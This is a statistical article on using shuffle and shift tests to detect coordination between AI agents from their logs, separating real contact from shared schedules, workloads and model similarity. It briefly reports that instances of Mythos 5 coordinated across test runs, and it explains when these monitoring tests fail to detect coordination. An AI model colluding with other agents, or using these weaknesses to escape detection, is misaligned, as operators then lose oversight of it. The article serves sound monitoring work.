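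*Constrained surrogates for arbitrary families of continuous probability distributions* (Moore and Altmann, 2026) gives three conditions for a valid set of surrogates: all its members are equally likely under the null hypothesis, it includes the real data, and starting from any other member would produce the same set. The set of all possible orderings of the data meets these conditions when the data are independent draws from one distribution.

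A hand-picked set of shuffles may make the test reject the null hypothesis too often. Hemerik and Goeman warn that this happens with "balanced" permutations, a subset that several researchers had used for its intuitive appeal. An analyst who discarded the surrogates that looked most like the real record would make a similar mistake, since those surrogates are the most likely to match its score.

### What a plain time shuffle destroys

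A plain shuffle preserves everything about a stream that doesn't depend on order, such as its mean, median and maximum. It destroys the link between the two streams, but also any bursts, daily rhythms and trends within each stream, because these all depend on order.

Bursts make chance overlap more variable. Suppose A and B each have their 100 active minutes in ten unbroken ten-minute stretches, which start only on ten-minute marks. If the agents are independent, they still share 10 minutes on average, but they share whole stretches at a time. About 6 percent of the time, they share at least three stretches, or 30 minutes. A plain shuffle scatters the minutes and gives a probability of 2 in a billion for sharing at least 30.

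Daily rhythms raise the average overlap. In the earlier example, both agents are switched off for 1,000 minutes of night and share the 10 bins expected by chance during the day. Shuffling moves about half of B's actions into the night, when A is off, so the surrogates share only 5 bins on average and the real overlap of 10 looks high.

Papadopoulos and Psannis isolated the effect of a trend by using random on–off series with no agents. In one set, the probability of a 1 fell from 0.50 to 0.021 over 12,000 steps. In the other, it stayed at the first set's overall average, about 0.1, so both sets had the same marginal entropy of 0.468 bits. All the series were independent. A shuffle test on transfer entropy flagged all 2,000 pairs with the trend and 116 of 2,000 (5.8 percent) without it, which is consistent with a 5 percent test. Drift makes independent series look related, as it does with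 sea levels in Venice and bread prices in London, and preserving marginal entropy does not prevent these false positives. Plain mutual information also flagged all 400 pairs of learning agents from separate runs when the early training period was included.

A longer log won't necessarily help. Romano and Tirlea (2020), in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, studied a related test of whether a series is correlated with its own previous value. When that correlation is zero but the series depends on its past in some other way, the false-positive rate can stay far above the chosen level however long the series is, in some cases close to 100 percent. The test may even indicate a positive correlation when the true one is negative. Romano and Tirlea corrected the test by dividing the correlation by an estimate of its standard error, which brings the false-positive rate back to the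 chosen level in long series if the dependence fades quickly enough.

Theiler and fellow physicists wanted to know whether irregular measurements of fluids, brain waves and sunspots contained nonlinear structure. They proposed a hierarchy of null hypotheses, each a possible explanation that the researcher tries to show is inadequate. Plain shuffling, which others had already applied to stock returns and quasar data, tests the simplest one, that the values are independent draws from one distribution. Surrogates for the higher levels also preserve features such as a series' correlation with its own past. The review *Surrogate time series* remarks that independence "is not an interesting null hypothesis for most time series problems", and the same is true of agent logs. *Exact Test of Independence Using Mutual Information* (2014) applies this approach to mutual information. Its surrogates keep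 the count of each ordered pair of consecutive symbols, which is one of several ways to preserve a stream's own structure.

### Shuffling names instead of times

An analyst can also keep each event's time fixed and shuffle which agent it belongs to, as Ghanem proposes for detecting collusion. The null hypothesis is then that the agents are interchangeable with respect to the outcome, for example that each supplier is equally likely to win a given auction. A time shuffle instead tests the hypothesis that the order of events carries no information.

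Suppose four suppliers secretly take turns winning 100 auctions, so each wins 25. An analyst who shuffles the names within each auction and records the most wins by any one supplier will find nothing, because that maximum can't fall below 25 in any shuffled copy. Shuffling the order of the auctions and measuring the mutual information between successive winners reveals the rotation. Each winner perfectly predicts the next, so the mutual information is 2 bits, compared with about 0.07 bits in the shuffled copies.

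Now suppose one supplier wins 70 auctions at random points in the sequence. The order of the wins carries no information, so the time shuffle detects nothing. The name shuffle gives each supplier about 25 wins, with a standard deviation of 4.3, so 70 wins is more than 10 standard deviations above the mean.

Neither result proves collusion. The frequent winner may have the lowest costs, and the platform may have assigned the turns. Shuffling names preserves shared rhythms and trends in the surrogates, but it assumes that honest agents would be interchangeable. Coding and reviewing agents are not interchangeable, and neither are agents built on different models. To find out whether A and B respond to each other, an analyst needs to disturb the timing. Shuffling names is more useful when many agents do the same job and some are suspected of receiving special treatment. Riedl's experiments on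 groups of language-model agents used both kinds of shuffle.

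## Bursts, drift and shuffles that respect time

A plain shuffle treats every order of B's 1,000 minutes as equally likely, which is rarely true of agents. An agent that has started a task usually acts in a burst of several minutes, so its stream depends on its own past (autocorrelation). Its rate of activity may also drift up or down over the log, which makes the stream non-stationary. Both properties produce false positives, but they need different remedies, because a shuffle that handles bursts well can fail completely on drift.

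### Counting bursts instead of minutes

In the earlier example with ten-minute bursts, the log has 100 slots, and each agent fills 10 of them. The agents share 30 minutes, or three bursts, while independent agents would share one on average. Independent agents share no bursts with probability 0.330, one with probability 0.408 and two with probability 0.202, so the probability that they share three or more, which is the p-value, is about 0.06.

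Ten-minute bins give counts of 3, 7, 7 and 83, the same proportions as before, so the mutual information estimate is still 0.026 bits. But far less evidence supports it, because once a burst has begun, its other nine minutes add nothing new. With 100 bins instead of 1,000, the chi-square statistic falls from 36 to 3.6, just short of the 3.84 needed for significance. A longer log would provide more evidence if the same pattern held. Over 2,000 minutes, the agents would share six bursts instead of the two expected by chance, and the p-value would be about 0.007.

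Autocorrelation can also inflate the estimate. In *Phase synchronization of fish schools through spatial gaps* (2026), de Lamo, Sánchez and colleagues filmed two schools of small fish in one tank and measured the mutual information between the schools' swimming directions. When an opaque wall separated the schools, each switched direction independently, so the true value should have been zero, but the estimate was 0.46 ± 0.07. Although each ten-minute recording had 30,000 frames, a school's direction depended on its own past for about 2.3 seconds, so the recording contained only about 260 separate stretches of behaviour. Their nearest-neighbour estimator probably inflated the estimate further, because successive frames are nearly always close together in both variables.

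De Lamo and colleagues corrected the estimate by shifting one school's record in time relative to the other's by a random lag longer than 2.3 seconds, repeating this 500 times, and subtracting the average result. The corrected values matched the predictions of their model of the two schools at every distance they tested.

### Sliding one stream past the other

This surrogate is a circular shift. The analyst moves B's whole stream by some lag and wraps the end round to the start, then recomputes the mutual information. The shift preserves every burst and gap except where the end of the log now meets the beginning. *INTENSE* (2026), a method for finding neurons whose activity is related to behaviour, uses circular shifts because its fluorescent signals take a second or two to fade and animals' movements are also strongly autocorrelated.

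Surrogates with short lags make the null too high, so the test will miss real links. If B's stream moves by one minute, each shared burst still overlaps for nine minutes, so at least 27 of the 30 shared minutes remain. Moving B in steps of ten minutes avoids this but allows only 99 surrogates, so the p-value can't go below 0.01.

Short recordings allow very few independent shifts. Geirnaert, Bertrand and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking*, compared four kinds of surrogate on brain recordings from 121 people who listened to a story. The loudness of speech is correlated with itself over about 2.5 seconds in either direction, so 100 independent shifts require a recording of at least 4.25 minutes. In five-second windows, circular shifts gave a null with a nonzero mean and a second peak at high correlations,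 because some surrogates were still partly aligned. Plain shuffling had the opposite problem. Its null was by far the narrowest of the four, which makes chance correlations look significant.

The wrap-round is a further weakness. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, avoids it with a linear shift:

1. Cut N bins from each end of A's stream and keep the central segment.
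2. Compare this segment with the simultaneous segment of B's stream, and then with the segments that start up to N bins earlier or later.
3. Count the number m of these 2N + 1 positions, including the true one, that score at least as high as the true one.
4. Report m/(N + 1) as the p-value.

The divisor is N + 1, although there are 2N + 1 positions, because neighbouring positions have similar scores. The proof is simplest for m = 1, where the true position must score higher than every other position within N bins. Two positions N or fewer bins apart can't both do this, so any run of N + 1 positions contains at most one such peak. If B's stream is stationary and unrelated to A's, every position is equally likely to be a peak, so the probability that the true position is one is at most 1/(N + 1).

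Harris tested the method on pairs of two-state series, 300 steps long, that jumped to a random state with probability 0.1 at each step. Fisher's exact test, which treats the steps as independent, usually detected a link between unrelated series. The linear shift with N = 19 detected one in only 10 of 1,000 unrelated pairs and in 869 of 1,000 linked pairs. The linear shift works on categories as well as numbers, and only one of the two series has to be stationary. However, it discards some data, and its p-value is conservative, about twice what simple ranking among the positions would give.

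### Moving blocks of time

A block shuffle cuts B's stream into blocks and randomly reorders them, keeping the order within each block. With ten-minute blocks that match the bursts, it reproduces the p-value of 0.06 in the running example. It also allows far more surrogates than a circular shift, since B's ten active blocks can be placed in the 100 slots in about 17 trillion ways.

The method assumes that what an agent does in one block doesn't depend on the block before. Blocks shorter than a typical burst split the bursts up, and one-minute blocks amount to a plain shuffle. Very long blocks leave too few arrangements. Five blocks of 200 minutes, for example, have only 120 possible orders. Bursts also vary in length and cross block boundaries, so a block several times as long as the typical burst is safer than one that barely contains it.

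### Randomising phases

Any series of numbers can be written as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Shifting each wave by a random amount, without changing its strength, and adding the waves back together gives a phase-randomised surrogate. The surrogate has the same autocorrelation as the original but rises and falls at different times. Even a short recording yields an unlimited number of surrogates.

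The implied null hypothesis is that the stream is a stationary, linear process with bell-curve statistics, and few agent logs fit that description. Applied to a stream of 0s and 1s, the method returns fractional and negative values, which can't represent actions. Geirnaert and colleagues note that it also destroys sharp onsets, such as the start of a sound, so it would erase the sudden start of a burst of commits too. The method is better suited to smooth measurements, such as a price or a server load, but it handles drift poorly even in those. Each surrogate is a sum of waves that complete whole cycles, so it must end close to where it began and can't reproduce a steady climb.

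### When behaviour drifts

Circular shifts and block shuffles preserve bursts, but they don't account for changes in the rate of activity. Suppose A and B are unconnected but both slow down, each acting in 70 of the first 250 minutes and 30 of the remaining 750. By chance they share about 70 × 70/250 = 19.6 minutes in the first period and 30 × 30/750 = 1.2 in the second, about 21 in total. Plain shuffles average 10 shared minutes, and 21 is nearly four standard deviations higher.

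Circular shifts also average exactly 10 coincidences. As B's stream slides through all 1,000 positions, each of A's 100 actions coincides once with each of B's 100 actions. That makes 10,000 coincidences, or 10 per position, however the actions are spread over time. A block shuffle averages about 10 for a similar reason. With all three methods, the two busy periods overlap in the original record but mostly don't in the surrogates.

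The statistician Udny Yule called such results "nonsense correlations" in 1926. The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them* gives a recent example. In 2021 the neuroscientist Guido Meijer showed, as satire, that the activity of 70 percent of neurons in a mouse brain correlated with cryptocurrency prices.

Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, measured how often various methods make this mistake. He simulated ten neurons with slowly drifting activity over 200 trials and tried to predict an unrelated behaviour from them. Standard regression found a significant relationship in all 1,000 simulations. Circular shifts and phase randomisation also gave greatly inflated false-positive rates. When predictions were tested on continuous blocks of held-out trials, the neurons still appeared to predict an unrelated, slowly varying behaviour 92 percent of the time,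 because a drift that spans the whole session appears in both the training and held-out trials. The linear shift gave false positives in just under 3 percent of simulations.

*INTENSE* cites a separate comparison in which circular shifts, combined with cross-validation, controlled the error rate on calcium-imaging data. The two findings are compatible if those recordings fluctuated over seconds but drifted little over the whole session.

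A single log doesn't always show whether a stream is stationary, because stationarity, as Harris defines it, concerns all the histories that could have occurred. A log that shows declining activity might come from a stationary agent whose activity wanders at random, or from a nonstationary agent that slows down in every deployment because it finishes the easy tasks first. Harris therefore defines a correlation between two time series as a relationship that holds across repetitions of the experiment, not just across the time points of one session.

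### Learning agents that never met

Papadopoulos and Psannis paired learning agents across separate runs. The agents played either the contribution game or a coordination race, in which the payoff depends on how many players arrive together. Each agent learned by trial and error. It started with entirely random moves and reduced their share on a fixed schedule, reaching 2 percent by round 7,823 of 12,000. Its actions therefore drifted even if no other agent affected it.

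With 2,000 pairs per game, the plain shuffle's false-positive rate over the full runs was 100 percent in the contribution game and 99.95 percent in the race. With circular shifts, the rates were still 100 and 98.2 percent, although Papadopoulos and Psannis had expected the shifts to fix the problem because they preserve each stream's own structure.

The false-positive rate stayed at 100 percent even when agents started from different levels of randomness or reduced it at different speeds. In artificial series, the test flagged all 1,800 pairs in which one series rose while the other fell. Learning also changes behaviour and so causes drift. With random moves fixed at 2 percent throughout, the false-positive rate was still 23.5 percent, and it was 44 percent for agents that learned with a neural network. Language-model agents in deployment have no schedule for reducing randomness, but a growing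 memory or a project that moves from planning to coding could make their streams drift too.

As a remedy, Papadopoulos and Psannis recommend a within-block shuffle, which keeps the blocks in place and changes only the order inside each one. It is easily confused with a block shuffle, which reorders the blocks and leaves their contents intact. If we shuffle B's minutes separately within the first 250 and the last 750, B still has 70 actions in the first period and 30 in the second. The surrogates then share about 21 minutes with A on average, as the real streams do.

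They compared this with two alternatives. One drops the first 8,000 rounds. The other keeps the whole run but measures influence given the stage of training, and also shuffles within blocks. The false-positive rates, for a test that should give 5 percent, were:

| Remedy | Contribution game, one learner per run | Contribution game, four learners | Coordination race, four learners |
|---|---|---|---|
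| Drop early training | 3.05% | 8.20% | 11.80% |
| Condition on stage of training | 5.05% | 20.25% | 8.55% |
| Within-block shuffle | 5.25% | 9.80% | 5.50% |

The within-block shuffle performed best overall, but no remedy brought the rate down to 5 percent in the contribution game with four learners. Dropping early training worked poorly in the race because many agents were still changing afterwards. In the one-learner game, 95.7 percent of the remaining streams passed the KPSS test, a standard check for stationarity, but only 56.8 percent passed in the race. An operator who plans to discard a warm-up period should run such a check on the remaining data.

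In the one-learner game, every setting tried from 16 to 256 blocks gave a false-positive rate consistent with 5 percent, but eight blocks gave 16.5 percent and four gave 78 percent. Blocks need to be short enough that activity stays nearly constant within each one. When Papadopoulos and Psannis made artificial series drift quickly enough to change within a block, the false-positive rate rose to 31.75 percent.

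A test that never detects anything also has a low false-positive rate, so the experiment included real links, in which one agent copied another's previous action with a set probability. At 4 percent copying, the within-block shuffle detected 82.5 percent of links, conditioning 58 percent and dropping early training 48.5 percent. The plain shuffle flagged 100 percent, but it also flagged 100 percent when there was no copying. The within-block shuffle is weaker when influence is slow, because changes that take longer than a block remain in the surrogates and the test treats them as drift. In runs where some agents' gradual decline in cooperation affected the learners, it detected 43 percent of links, while dropping early training detected 57.5 percent.

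A within-block shuffle also destroys bursts, so it isn't suitable on its own for a log that has both bursts and drift. Shuffling ten-minute pieces within blocks of several hours is a reasonable compromise.

### Removing the trend first

Analysts often try to remove the drift before testing. Subtracting the local average, the obvious method, does nothing for on–off streams. It makes every 1 positive and every 0 negative, so converting back to "acted" and "did not act" restores the original stream. Papadopoulos and Psannis confirmed that this changed none of 12,000 values. When they kept the fractional values instead, the test flagged all 40 unconnected pairs, because the size of each value showed how far the run had progressed.

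Taking the difference between each value and the one before it reduced the false-positive rate to 5 percent in the same experiments. But the test then measures whether changes in A's activity predict changes in B's. An agent that keeps acting also looks the same as one that stays idle, since both appear as 0 in the differenced stream.

A more elaborate approach predicts each value from the one before and analyses only the prediction errors. Harris found that this left slow trends in his simulated neurons and produced too many false positives. He advises against following it with a test that assumes independent samples, unless the analyst has checked the whole procedure on data with no real link.

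### Swapping runs

If the same agents have done the same job several times, a trial swap can create the null by pairing A's stream from one run with B's stream from another. The timing within each stream is unchanged, so its bursts, rhythms and drift remain, and any trend that recurs in every run also appears in the swapped pairs. Neuroscientists have long used this idea to compare the activity of two neurons, and *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling (2011)* describes it as the basis of "shuffle correction".

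With n runs, the analyst averages the mutual information over the n real pairs, then does the same for all n! ways of matching A's runs with B's. The p-value is the share of these matchings, including the real one, whose average is at least as high as the real one's. The test is valid if the agents are unconnected and the runs of at least one agent are exchangeable. Harris found no excess of false positives with this method, even on drifting signals.

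The number of runs limits how small the p-value can be. With n runs, the minimum is 1/n!, which is 0.17 for three runs and 0.042 for four. Harris recommends at least five runs, for which the minimum is 0.008.

Permute-match tests get more evidence from few runs. The mutual information of every pairing goes in a grid, with A's runs as rows and B's as columns, so the real pairs lie on the diagonal. A perfect match occurs when every diagonal entry is the largest in its column, meaning each of B's streams has higher mutual information with A's stream from the same run than with A's stream from any other run.

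If the agents are unconnected, the probability of a perfect match is at most 1/nⁿ. With A's streams held fixed, a stream of B's has some probability pᵢ of fitting A's run i best, and pᵢ is the same for all of B's streams because B's runs are independent and alike. A perfect match requires B's first run to fit A's first best, B's second to fit A's second best, and so on, which has probability p₁p₂…pₙ. The pᵢ add up to 1, so their product is largest when each equals 1/n.

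In the sequential version, the analyst decides in advance whether to check columns or rows first. A perfect match on the first check gives a p-value of 1/nⁿ. If only the second check succeeds, the p-value is 2/nⁿ. If both fail, the analyst reports the ordinary trial-swap result. This fallback doesn't add false positives at any threshold, because a perfect match already guarantees the smallest p-value in the ordinary test. Three runs can now give a p-value as low as 0.037, and four can give 0.004. Such small values matter most to an operator who has to correct for testing many pairs.

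Swapping streams between runs requires the runs of both agents to be independent and identically distributed. For agent logs, each run must have the same task, starting state and model version, with no memory carried over. Test environments can meet these conditions. The live agents in *Agents of Chaos* would not, because they had lasting memory. Anderson describes instances of Mythos 5 that coordinated across test runs, so streams from different runs could also be linked. The swapped pairs would then score too high, and the test could miss the coordination.

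An operator with one long deployment could treat each day as a run. Geirnaert and colleagues do something similar with their preferred method of the four they compared, which pairs a brain response with speech from elsewhere in the recording. Swapping days preserves a daily rhythm that both agents share, but the days must be comparable. If the work queue is long on Tuesday and short on Wednesday, both agents will be busier on Tuesday, and their real pairings will match more closely than the swapped ones even if the agents have no contact.

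An operator who can randomise one of the streams can do better with what Harris calls the pseudosession method, which he considers the most reliable of those he compared. Suppose the operator releases tasks to A at random times and wants to know whether B reacts. The surrogates are new release schedules generated by the same random process. If B does not react, the real schedule should predict B's actions no better than the surrogates do. The test remains valid however much B's behaviour drifts, and because the operator controls the timing, a positive result shows that the releases affected B.

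The table lists the surrogates by the kind of log each one suits.

| Kind of log | Surrogate | What it keeps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one stream has no bursts, rhythm or drift | Plain shuffle | How often each action occurs | Too many false positives if both streams have such structure |
| Long, with short bursts and a steady rate | Circular shift | Bursts and the gaps between them | Drift; too few usable lags in a short log |
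| Bursty, with one stream known to be stationary | Linear shift | The order of events, with no wrap-round | Lost data and some lost power |
| Bursts with clear breaks between them and a steady rate | Block shuffle | The order inside each block | Drift; blocks that cut through bursts |
| Slow drift with few bursts | Within-block shuffle | The level of activity in each block | Fast drift; missed slow influence |
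| Smooth numerical measurements with no trend | Phase randomisation | Autocorrelation | On–off data, sudden onsets and drift |
| Several comparable runs | Trial swap or permute-match | Everything within each stream | Conditions that differ between runs and affect both agents |
| One stream randomised by the operator | Redrawn schedule | The other stream, unchanged | Needs control over the deployment |

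## Telling coordination from shared workload

Agents that run on the same timetable or serve the same customers are statistically dependent, even if they never communicate. A test of independence should flag them, including when its surrogates preserve only each stream's own bursts. To learn whether the agents also respond to each other, an analyst has to identify what they share, then either account for it in the calculation or change it.

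### What unconnected agents have in common

Schedules are the simplest common cause. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) ran thirteen agents for a week on Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents. A scheduler woke each agent about every 20 minutes, and all thirteen followed the same instruction file, HEARTBEAT.md. Its steps included answering comments, reading the 25 newest posts, commenting on three of them and writing a new post if the agent had something to say.

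Suppose two such agents act only in the minute they wake, and both wake on the hour, at 20 past and at 40 past. Both are active in the same 5 percent of minutes, so their mutual information equals the full entropy of either stream, 0.286 bits. That is eleven times the value for A and B in the running example. Circular shifts work poorly as a null for streams this regular. Because the schedule repeats every 20 minutes, one in every 20 shifts realigns the streams exactly, and the p-value is 0.05 however long the log is and whether or not the agents are also in contact.

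Most Moltbook agents post on a looser schedule. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, describes a "heartbeat" on which agents wake every four hours or more to browse the forum and decide whether to post. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. The ratio was below 0.5, which indicates fairly regular posting, for 15.3 percent of accounts. It was above 1, which indicates irregular posting, for 54.8 percent. Li attributes the irregular posting to people who prompt their agents by hand. If so, a shared heartbeat could explain matching times for only a minority of accounts. But agents prompted by hand can also post at similar times without coordinating, because people in the same time zone sleep at the same hours.

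Agents also act together because they see the same things. A customer's ticket may go to two agents at once, or a news story may move the price that several trading agents follow. If two of Wilson and colleagues' agents woke at the same time, they would see almost the same 25 posts at the top of the forum. If each picked three at random, their picks would overlap in 33 percent of sessions. An analyst who repeatedly saw them comment on the same posts might suspect that one was following the other.

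Shared instructions affect what agents write as well as when. Li found the phrase "my human", which agents used for their owners, in 17.2 percent of Moltbook content before a shutdown in early February 2026. The platform's instruction file used the same phrase, so agents may have picked it up there, although it looked like a custom that had spread from agent to agent. Shared tools have a similar effect on code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (2026) reports that AI coding assistants appear to standardise style and implementation while overall approaches to a problem stay diverse. Two coding agents may therefore match closely if the analyst classifies commits by style, but hardly at all if the analyst classifies them by what they do.

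Failures are easy to overlook because they leave gaps instead of events. Wilson and colleagues ran all thirteen agents on one server. The forum's rate limits (caps on how many requests an agent may send) and shortages of server resources interrupted some sessions, and the researchers restarted them by hand, occasionally at a different frequency. Silences and catch-up bursts could therefore coincide across agents. A shared server can also let one agent affect another without either adjusting to the other. If A's session uses up the memory, B's session stalls, and the two streams will look as if the agents were taking turns.

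### Similar models make similar mistakes

Agents may also resemble one another because the models behind them do. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 language models from more than twenty labs for one-word answers to 96 prompts, in separate conversations. "Oak" made up 95 percent of the trees named, and when the prompt was to pick a word, 46 percent of answers were "serendipity". In 28 of the 96 categories, at least 80 percent of answers were the same. Models that avoided the most common answer mostly gave the same second choice. For example, 91 percent of the condiments other than ketchup were mustard. The 87 models from major labs were at least as uniform as the whole group, so small or obscure models don't explain the similarity.

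This uniformity produces mutual information when the prompts vary. Suppose a work queue sends two agents the same prompt, chosen at random from eight equally likely categories, and each agent always gives the favourite answer. Their answers then have 3 bits of mutual information even if the agents have no contact, but zero bits conditional on the prompt.

Shared errors show the effect of model similarity more clearly than shared successes, because two good models will agree on most correct answers anyway. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared 71 models on a leaderboard of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, against 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten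 options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

Random guessing is an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) included an exploratory check with a stricter baseline that preserved how often each model gave each wrong answer. The two smaller of three Claude models still made the same mistakes as GPT models more often than this baseline predicted.

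Using models from different families helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had 15 open models judge whether claims were true, and read the verdicts from the models' internal activity with a simple classifier. The correlation between two models' errors was 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another type of classifier it rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent. If the two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both accept a false claim with probability

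p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

Suppose two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4 percent of the time. With a correlation of 0.26 between their errors, this rises to 8.2 percent, and with a correlation of 0.36, to 9.8 percent.

The shuffle test would easily detect correlations this large. With error rates of 20 percent and a correlation of 0.26, the mutual information between the two models' errors is 0.043 bits, compared with 0.026 for A and B. Over 1,000 false claims, the chi-square statistic would be about 60, well above the 3.84 needed for significance. Two checkers from different families would therefore clearly fail a test of independence even if they had never communicated.

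Pairwise figures can also understate how often a whole population acts alike. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2 percent of the problems, whereas a standard model fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted about 2 percent. The 5.2 percent figure is based on only 17 problems, but the low end of its 95 percent interval is 3 percent, which is still above the prediction.

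### The running example with the workload known

Agents A and B were both active in 30 of the 1,000 minutes, against 10 expected by chance. A plain shuffle produces at least that much overlap about once in 500 million tries. Suppose both agents serve the same ticket queue, which was busy in 200 of the minutes. Each agent acted in 76 of the busy minutes and 24 of the 800 quiet ones.

| | Minutes | A acts | B acts | Shared if independent | Shared in the log |
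|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy | 200 | 76 | 76 | 76 × 76/200 = 28.88 | 29 |
| Quiet | 800 | 24 | 24 | 24 × 24/800 = 0.72 | 1 |
| Total | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 29.60 | 30 |

Independent agents with this workload would share 29.6 minutes on average, so the 30 shared minutes in the log are not evidence of contact. The earlier figure of 10 came from assuming that B was equally likely to act in any minute.

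A stratified shuffle turns this comparison into a test. The analyst shuffles B's symbols separately within the busy minutes and within the quiet ones, so every surrogate has 76 actions in busy minutes and 24 in quiet ones, as the log does. Across the surrogates, the number of shared minutes has a mean of 29.6 and a standard deviation of about 3.4. Roughly half of them reach 30, so the p-value is about 0.5.

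*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) calls this a local permutation test and states that it is valid only if the values are exchangeable within each group. The within-block shuffle for drifting agents works the same way, with the period of the log as the group. If A and B act in bursts, single minutes aren't exchangeable even within the busy periods, so the analyst should move whole bursts among those periods.

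The matching statistic is conditional mutual information, the average mutual information within groups, weighted by how common each group is:

I(X;Y|Z) = Σ p(z) I(X;Y | Z = z).

Conditional mutual information is zero if and only if X and Y are independent at every value of Z. In the running example, the estimate is 0.2 × 0.000005 + 0.8 × 0.00009 ≈ 0.0001 bits. Independent agents would produce an average estimate of about 0.0014 bits, because each of the two groups adds its own upward bias. Knowing whether a minute is busy gives 0.122 bits about whether A acts, nearly five times as much as B's action gives when the workload is unknown.

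Accounting for workload also makes real coordination harder to detect. Under the plain shuffle, A and B need 17 shared minutes for the excess to be significant. Under the stratified shuffle they need about 36, so the test would usually miss a real link that added four or five shared minutes.

### When workload has many levels

The labels "busy" and "quiet" may be too coarse. Suppose the queue was very long in 100 of the busy minutes, when each agent acted 56 times, and moderately long in the other 100, when each acted 20 times. Independent agents would then share, on average, 31.4 minutes in the first group, 4 in the second and 0.7 in the quiet period, or about 36 in total. That is just enough for significance, so an analyst who had only the two labels would wrongly flag such a pair about half the time.

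Finer groups reduce this error, but a queue length or a server load can take so many values that few minutes share exactly the same one. Runge (2017), in *Conditional independence testing based on a nearest-neighbor estimator of conditional mutual information*, avoids fixed groups. To build a surrogate, the method takes each minute, finds the minutes with the most similar workload, and replaces A's value with the value from one of them. A's stream keeps most of its relationship to the workload but loses any further link to B. In Runge's simulations, the surrogates reproduced the null distribution reliably even with small samples and several workload variables. The survey *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026) notes that the permutation step is necessary because the estimator's distribution under the null has no tractable formula.

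A plain shuffle isn't a substitute. *Modeling mandatory and discretionary lane changes using dynamic interaction networks* (2022), a traffic study that uses Runge's method, explains that permuting one variable freely also breaks its link to the variable the analyst wants to hold fixed. In the running example, only about 20 of B's 100 actions would fall in busy minutes after a plain shuffle, instead of 76. This invalidates a test that counts shared minutes. The effect on conditional mutual information is subtler. When an estimator has to pool minutes with slightly different workloads, its error depends on how strongly the agents follow the workload, and in plainly shuffled data they don't follow it at all.

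Tessera and colleagues measured same-step coupling between game-playing agents. They conditioned on what each agent could see, which is a sensible way to account for a shared situation. But they built the null by shuffling each agent's actions within a whole episode, which also separates the actions from the observations. Scores above that null may therefore include dependence that the observations explain.

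Berrett, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *The conditional permutation test for independence while controlling for confounders*, keep all the original values but make some orders more likely than others. If q(b|z) is the probability of B's symbol b at workload z, the test gives the order π a probability proportional to

q(b_π(1)|z₁) × q(b_π(2)|z₂) × … × q(b_π(N)|z_N).

Take one busy and one quiet minute, and suppose B acted in exactly one of them. B acts in 38 percent of busy minutes and 3 percent of quiet ones, so the action should go to the busy minute with probability

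(0.38 × 0.97)/(0.38 × 0.97 + 0.62 × 0.03) ≈ 0.95.

Repeating such choices over many pairs of minutes produces a surrogate in which B still favours busy periods. The method can handle many workload variables at once, but it needs a good estimate of q. Berrett and colleagues bound how far errors in that estimate can raise the false-positive rate.

### The limits of accounting for workload

All these methods rest on an assumption that can't be fully checked from the data. In *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, Shah and Peters (2018) proved a limit on tests of whether X and Y are independent given a continuous variable Z. If such a test has a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent for every conditionally independent distribution, its power is at most 5 percent against every real dependence. At any sample size, it is no better than ignoring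 the log and reporting a link at random one time in 20. This limit doesn't apply to ordinary independence, for which a permutation test can be both valid and useful.

The reason is that a continuous measure almost never takes the same value twice, so there are almost never two minutes with the same workload to swap. The later decimal places of the workload could, in principle, carry a signal that both agents follow. An analyst can dismiss that possibility only by assuming that agents behave almost identically at almost identical workloads. That assumption is usually reasonable for a ticket queue, but it is a judgement about the deployment that the analyst can't verify from the log. The theorem doesn't apply when Z has only a few values, so the test with busy and quiet minutes is sound if those labels capture the whole workload.

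Shah and Peters recommend a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. It predicts each agent's actions from the workload, multiplies the two prediction errors in each minute, and checks whether the average product differs from zero. In the running example, the prediction for each agent is 0.38 in busy minutes and 0.03 in quiet ones. The products add up to 30 − 29.6 = 0.4, which is about 0.1 standard errors from zero. The predictions need only be moderately accurate, but the test misses links that cancel out, as when agents act together while the queue is busy and avoid each other while it is quiet.

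An unrecorded common cause is a harder problem. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove that for any pattern of agreement among m models with yes-or-no outcomes, there is some hidden variable with at most 2ᵐ values that would make the models independent if we knew its value. For A and B, the values could be "both act", "only A acts", "only B acts" and "neither acts". Each value fixes what both agents do, so once it is known, A's behaviour adds no information about B's. Logs alone therefore can't exclude a hidden common cause, and the practical question is whether anything in the deployment could plausibly be one.

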